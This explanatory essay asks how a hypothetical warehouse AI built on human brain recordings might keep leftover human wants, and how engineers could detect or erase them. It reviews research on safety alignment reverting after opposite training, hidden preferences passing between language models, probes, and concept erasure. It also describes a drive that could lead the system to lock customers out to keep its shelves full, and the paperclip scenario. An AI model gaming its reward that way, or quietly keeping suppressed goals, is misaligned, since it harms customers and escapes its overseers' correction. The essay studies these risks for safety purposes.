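A preference that new training has suppressed can also return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers to risky questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on the bad ones. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which the researchers interpreted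 as a return to the behaviour learned in the original training. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more original training data.

Their explanation depends on the sizes of the data sets. They treat a model as something that compresses all its training data at once, and derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs it:

size of data set × loss of fit to that data set ≈ the same for each data set

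Suppose a predictor learned from ten million segments of human recordings and then from 10,000 examples of good shelf-stacking. By this rule, a later disturbance would damage its fit to the shelf-stacking examples a thousand times as much as its fit to the human recordings. Ji and colleagues compare the larger data set to a stiff spring and the smaller one to a soft spring, joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the soft spring more.

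They also tested whether a model resists moving away from its original state. They saved three snapshots during training, then trained later snapshots on earlier ones' answers and earlier snapshots on later ones' answers. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the size of the gap varied. For one Llama model the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, while in another case they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. This evidence is weaker because the two directions used different texts, and the earlier snapshots' answers may have been easier to predict.

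The models in these experiments reverted only when they were trained in the opposite direction, so the result is most relevant to a company that keeps updating its predictor. Adding a batch of new recordings each month could bring back the lunch breaks along with whatever improvement the company wanted. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), finds that the examples that conflict most with the model's current behaviour contribute most to the reversion, so the company might leave out the recordings that conflict most with the new drive.

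If the rule also holds for a predictor trained on brain data, its human habits should be easier to displace than a language model's, because recordings are scarce compared with text. But Ji and colleagues tested only language models, and their derivation assumes a particular data distribution, which they say needs checking.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest without mentioning cats. The student then names cats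 more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for cats could pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers, but the transfer largely required the two to have the same base model. Their mathematical argument is that two networks that start from the same weights respond to a training step in related ways, so a step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its other behaviour in the teacher's direction. This makes the finding a less alarming precedent than it first seems for brain recordings, where the worry is that a liking for chocolate might survive in recordings of someone sorting her post.

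Later work has loosened that requirement, but the reason for it still holds. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose training histories are public and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal was stronger than that of every comparison student. The comparison students' teacher had no favourite animal.

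| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared starting weights are strictly necessary. One student shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher, yet its preference rose by 61.1 points. But such cases are rare, and in other experiments transfer also dropped between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers after training on a million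 number lists from a Qwen teacher. A Llama student trained on the same lists did so in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher's answers to general instructions could pass on the skill of counting letters. Students with the teacher's base model improved by 16.8 points in one version and 32.5 in another, while a student with a different base scored 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for its control.

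One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher model's preference corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, and that much of this direction's effect on unrelated text is specific to that model.

Even between identical models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the small add-on they trained instead of the full network, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. (Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a different model.) It also depended on the prompt. In one case, 50.4 per cent of a student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, compared with 12.9 per cent when it used none.

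A brain and a predictor share no starting weights, and their architectures differ far more than those of two language models. Subliminal learning therefore gives little reason to expect a predictor to pick up a want from brain activity unrelated to that want. The predictor could still pick it up from activity that does reflect it, which is reason enough for concern.

The risk is more serious if the company trains a replacement system on the first system's stock records, starting from the same base predictor. The two systems would then be as closely related as the teacher and student in the experiments where transfer was strongest, so deleting every record that mentions chocolate might not stop the replacement from picking up the liking for it. Starting the replacement from a different base would lower the risk, but the company would still have to test it because Tang found occasional large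 transfers.

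## Could residual motivation be found and removed, and should it be?

The warehouse company would have to find residual motivation before deciding what to do about it. Nobody has run a full set of tests on a brain predictor with a drive module attached, but researchers have tried most of the methods separately on networks trained on scalp recordings (EEG), images or text.

### Looking for hunger inside the predictor

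The engineers would start with *probes*, simple statistical models trained to estimate a person's hunger from the predictor's internal activity. They would fit one probe to each layer of the network, using recordings from people whose hunger levels they knew.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows how well probes can work on brain data. The researchers took three networks trained on EEG and adapted to five clinical tasks, such as detecting depression and scoring sleep. They probed for 63 standard measurements of brain waves, which gave 945 combinations of network, task and measurement. In 847 of these combinations, the probe clearly beat probes trained on shuffled or random values.

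A probe that passes may still have found something other than hunger. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) report in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* that the activity of such networks depends heavily on whose brain was recorded. An earlier evaluation had reported up to 90 per cent accuracy at detecting chronic stress, but the same people appeared in its training and test data. When Lin and colleagues tested on new people, accuracy was between 43 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A hunger probe could likewise learn to recognise the people who tended to skip lunch. To prevent this, the company could record everyone both hungry and full, and test the probe on people left out of its training data.

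Probes also find only what engineers think to look for. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a more open-ended search using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a few active features from a large set. The researchers put one inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The same tool could give the company a list of features to inspect, including wants nobody had thought to label. It would still miss any want absent from the recordings used for the search.

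### Changing the variable and watching the choice

The EEG researchers also tested whether the networks used the information the probes had found. They removed each measurement from a network's activity at the layer where their probe read it best, then ran the remaining layers unchanged. In 648 of the 847 combinations, performance on the clinical task fell by more than it did when they removed a random part of the activity. In the other 199, nearly a quarter, the information was present but they could not show that the network used it.

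The warehouse engineers would do the same with hunger and count trips to the vending machine. If the number of trips didn't change, hunger could still be a cause. In their review *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often can't remove an unwanted behaviour by disabling the units involved, because other parts of the network do the same job.

The engineers could also reverse the variable rather than remove it. *MidSteer* (2026) gives formulas for both edits. Removal stops the network's activity from varying with hunger, and reversal makes it vary just as strongly in the opposite direction. If the reversal made hungry and full people swap their choices at the vending machine, that would be strong evidence that the variable controls the choice, at least in the situations tested.

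### Making human and module preferences disagree

The company would next need situations in which a person and the module choose differently. Suppose the two agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary warehouse choices. A system that followed only human preferences would match the module 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes might look like clumsiness. The engineers should therefore score the other 50 choices separately and create more like them.

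Mineault and colleagues propose a similar set of conflicts for AI agents, modelled on experiments in which an animal must risk something unpleasant to get a reward. They would count it as a success if the agents treated risk and delay much as people and animals do. For the warehouse company, the same result could be a sign of residual motivation.

Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If the system follows a human want in one situation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 situations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a failure. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system that makes 5,000 choices a day could still fail 15 times a day. The calculation also covers only the kinds of situation that the engineers sampled, which might not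 include a fire or a colleague in tears.

### Changing what the module needs

Some human preferences would pass these tests because they happen to match what the module rewards. Suppose chocolate sells fastest, so the module gives the most reward for filling the chocolate shelf. A system with a leftover human liking for chocolate would also fill that shelf first. The engineers could separate the two by changing the module's need so that it rewards leaving the chocolate shelf empty for cleaning. If the system keeps filling the shelf, the module's present need is not controlling the choice. The cause could be a human liking or a habit formed under the module's earlier rewards. Testing a copy of the system that had never received those rewards would help to show which.

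The engineers should change the need in small steps, including levels they did not use when they tuned the system, because a warehouse system that follows the module on a normal day might stop doing so when half the shelves are empty. García Alanis and colleagues recommend testing brain models in this way, using inputs held back from tuning, and plotting how the chance of a response rises with input strength. In their simulation, a network trained on pushes predicted the effect of one push slightly stronger than any in its training, but they treat this as evidence for small extrapolations only.

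### Leaving out the reward regions

If the tests did find human wants, the company could train a new predictor without recordings from the OFC, the ACC and the striatum. This would exclude the best-known value signals, but reward signals reach almost the whole brain, and the recorded behaviour would still reflect what people wanted.

Lin and colleagues tried something comparable with personal identity by removing the *aperiodic background* from the EEG. This is the part of the signal without a regular rhythm, and it differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. Removing it made a probe 9 to 19 percentage points worse at identifying people in two of their three networks. In the third, REVE, it made no measurable difference, perhaps because the network could identify people from other parts of the signal.

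Leaving regions out would also remove information that has little to do with appetite. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maël Donoso reviews evidence that the ACC tracks how quickly the surroundings are changing and how much there is to gain by exploring. The lower part of the striatum responds when a person confirms a new rule. A predictor trained without these regions would have less data on how people notice that a plan has stopped working, and a warehouse system might benefit more from that data than from the removal of a liking for chocolate.

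### Erasing hunger from the network

The engineers could instead keep all the recordings and erase hunger from the predictor's activity. A *linear* probe would try to detect hunger from a weighted sum of that activity. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, by the usual measures of error, such a probe does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activity is the same for hungry and full people.

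The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. It first rescales the activity to vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction along which activity varies with hunger, moves every state to the average along that direction, and undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a predictor has only two internal units and four equally common states.

| Person | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
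|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hungry | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Full | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Before the erasure, unit 1 averages 1 in hungry people and −1 in full people, while unit 2 averages 0 in both. The units are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets unit 1 to its overall average of 0. A linear probe trained in the usual way on the edited activity then gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being hungry.

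But unit 2's activity still varies more in hungry people. Its square is 4 when a person is hungry and 1 when she is full, so a probe that squares the activity classifies every case correctly. The predictor's next layer could recover hunger just as easily, so the system might keep visiting the vending machine even after the linear probe no longer detects hunger.

The edit also sets unit 1 to the average of the recorded people. In this example that average is halfway between hungry and full, but it would be closer to hungry if most of them had missed lunch. The engineers can fix this by adding a constant that moves unit 1 to −1 in every state. This constant does not make hunger any easier to read.

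Real networks can also keep nonlinear traces of erased information. Lin and colleagues used LEACE to erase personal identity from three networks on four data sets, and a linear probe's accuracy fell to chance in all 12 cases. In REVE, however, a nonlinear probe could still recover some identity information.

Stronger methods exist, but they can make the activity less useful. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that an attribute gets steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions of the activity, but the discarded dimensions may hold other useful information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also finds a trade-off between erasing an attribute and keeping the activity useful, though its method resists nonlinear probes better than earlier ones. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), those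 earlier nonlinear methods offered only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

### When hunger is mixed with something useful

Erasing hunger would do more damage if the company needed a signal correlated with hunger. Suppose the system uses attention to food to find the right shelf, and 80 per cent of the hungry people in the recordings were attending to food, compared with 20 per cent of the full people. A unit that is 1 when a person attends to food and 0 otherwise would then average 0.8 in hungry people and 0.2 in full people.

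A linear eraser has to make those averages equal. It could flatten the unit, which would destroy the attention signal. It could also use other traces of hunger to lower the scores of hungry people and raise those of full people. But then, among people attending to food, the hungry ones would score lower than the full ones, and a probe could read hunger from that difference.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this problem is general. When a useful variable and an unwanted one are associated, no edit can hide the unwanted one from linear probes both overall and within each group while keeping the useful one linearly readable. The useful variable also gives the unwanted one away. In the example, someone who knew only who was attending to food could rank a random hungry person above a random full one with probability

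0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8

counting ties as half.

He and colleagues therefore designed a version of LEACE that removes the unwanted difference separately within each group and leaves the useful signal alone. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the useful variable was a collapsed lung and the unwanted one was whether the patient had a chest tube. After ordinary LEACE, a probe for the tube did worse overall than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the removal had worked. But probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and the tube was not much easier to detect within each diagnosis. X-rays are very different from brain recordings, but the mathematics does not depend on where the data come from.

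The identity of an outcome could be just as hard to separate from its value. If the recorded people nearly always preferred chocolate to nuts, an eraser that removed the difference between liked and disliked snacks would also remove much of the difference between chocolate and nuts. Planning would be hard to separate from value for the same reason if people mostly planned ahead for things they wanted.

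Erasure can also help. Lin and colleagues found that erasing identity made conditions such as resting and doing mental arithmetic easier to detect when they had recorded each person in both. The gain was 6 to 12 percentage points in their main data sets. But people with Alzheimer's disease have it in every recording, so erasing all linear differences between people would erase the linear signs of the disease too. The company's eraser would be more likely to work on mixed recordings of hungry and full people.

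### Measuring or controlling need during recording

The company could make hunger an explicit input instead of trying to delete it. Technicians would record when each person last ate and how hungry she felt, and perhaps take a blood sample. The predictor would receive these results along with the brain activity. The engineers could then set the hunger input to "not hungry" in every rollout, or let the drive module control it.

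However, the brain activity already contains signs of hunger, so the predictor might learn to rely on those and largely ignore the new input. The networks in García Alanis and colleagues' simulation did learn to use an explicit input, but their data contained no other information about how strong each push was. The engineers could check by feeding the predictor false hunger levels. If its forecasts hardly changed, setting the input to "full" would have very little effect.

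Measured hunger also varies with the time of day, tiredness and other factors. Recording people while brain stimulation or a drug changes their appetite would separate hunger from some of these factors, because the experimenters would decide when hunger changed. It would also show how strongly the brain responds to an intervention, which passive recordings cannot show.

One dose would not be enough, since García Alanis and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of stimulation across the brain depend on its settings. The most obvious source of such data is mice with artificially activated hunger or thirst neurons, whose recordings would include drives that don't match the body's needs. In people, a drug that reduces appetite might also cause nausea, and the predictor could easily learn the two as one signal.

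### Retraining the value stage

Another approach would keep what the predictor has learned about perception and planning, reset the part that turns expected outcomes into values, and retrain that part on the module's rewards. This assumes that the network has such a part. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, the same measurement could be most readable at different depths in different networks. Engineers might therefore have to search for the part in every new predictor, and might find it spread over many layers.

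Retraining can also strengthen something unwanted. When Lin and colleagues trained their EEG networks further to detect conditions such as stress and Alzheimer's disease, the share of variation due to who the person was rose in all 12 cases, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share due to the condition rose consistently only where earlier research had established an EEG marker for it. In the warehouse, a retrained value stage might rely more on a hungry person's attention to food if that attention predicted which shelves needed filling. The company would therefore have to repeat its tests after every round of training.

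None of these remedies would be enough by itself. The explicit input looks like the most useful starting point, because the engineers could test whether the predictor uses it and could also use the measurements it requires to train probes and erasers.

### The case for keeping human value signals

Donoso, who works for the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, would put more human value signals into AI. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", they would also record the raters' brains. Training would try to maximise the average of

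*r*(*x*, *y*) + *αB*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( *π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*) )

*x* is a request, *y* is an answer, *r* is the predicted rating, and *B* is a number derived from activity in regions such as the OFC or the striatum. The weight *α* sets how much the brain signal counts. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, where *π* is the new probability of the answer and *π*₀ is the old one.

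Suppose one answer has a predicted rating of 0.6 and a brain signal of 0.1, while another has 0.5 and 0.4. If *α* is 0.5 and we ignore the penalty, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.70, so the brain signal reverses the ranking.

Donoso argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and that some valuation happens automatically, without any intention to express it. Raters could wear EEG headsets at little extra cost, and a second network could predict *B* for answers without EEG recordings. Signals of confidence could be used to give more weight to ratings that people were sure of. The proposal is theoretical, though Donoso cites a recent study that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation.

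But an automatic brain signal can reflect things other than the quality of an answer. A rater's brain might respond more to the second answer because it is wiser, because it flatters her, or because it mentions food when she is hungry. Donoso suggests recording signs of novelty, effort and bodily state to correct for such effects, which would require separating them from value. A rater also can't withhold a brain response as she could a rating, and Donoso accepts that the method would need stronger consent rules and protection for freedom of thought.

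### Choosing which motives to keep

Mineault and colleagues suggest inferring human reward functions and building only the relevant ones into AI, leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They add that the right values for an AI may differ from a person's, because people and AI might come into conflict if they competed for the same role.

This is a better aim than copying everything, but it depends on identifying the reward functions first, and the review gives reasons to doubt that brain data can reveal them yet. Scores for how well vision models match the brain had barely improved in six years. In one language study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in English speakers listening to podcasts. If networks with such different goals fit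 the same recordings equally well, a good fit is not enough to identify the brain's goal. Distinguishing a wish to lead a team well from a wish for power would be harder still.

The same review contains an argument for keeping some human motives as a restraint. It uses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them, including people. An agent whose drives fade as they are satisfied, as hunger does, would gain less and less from each extra paperclip. An agent that cared about others would avoid making them suffer, and a cautious one would avoid drastic changes it couldn't undo.

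The warehouse module might have a similar flaw. It rewards full shelves, which would stay full if no customer could get in. A system without human motives might therefore lock the doors, but one that had learned from shop workers would be less likely to try, since they almost never do this during opening hours and usually dislike upsetting customers.

The company would be unwise to depend on this restraint. The recordings would contain impatience and grudges as well as kindness, and a large enough reward or further training might overcome the restraint. While it lasted, it would also hide the flaw in the drive, because the engineers would see full shelves and open doors and conclude that they had specified the drive correctly.

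The module's designers could write some of the restraint into it themselves, for example by rewarding sales as well as full shelves and giving no extra reward once the shelves are 95 per cent full. Concern for other people is much harder to specify, so it is the motive from the recordings with the strongest case for being kept. But the company should first test this concern as thoroughly as it tests hunger, and make it an explicit part of the design.
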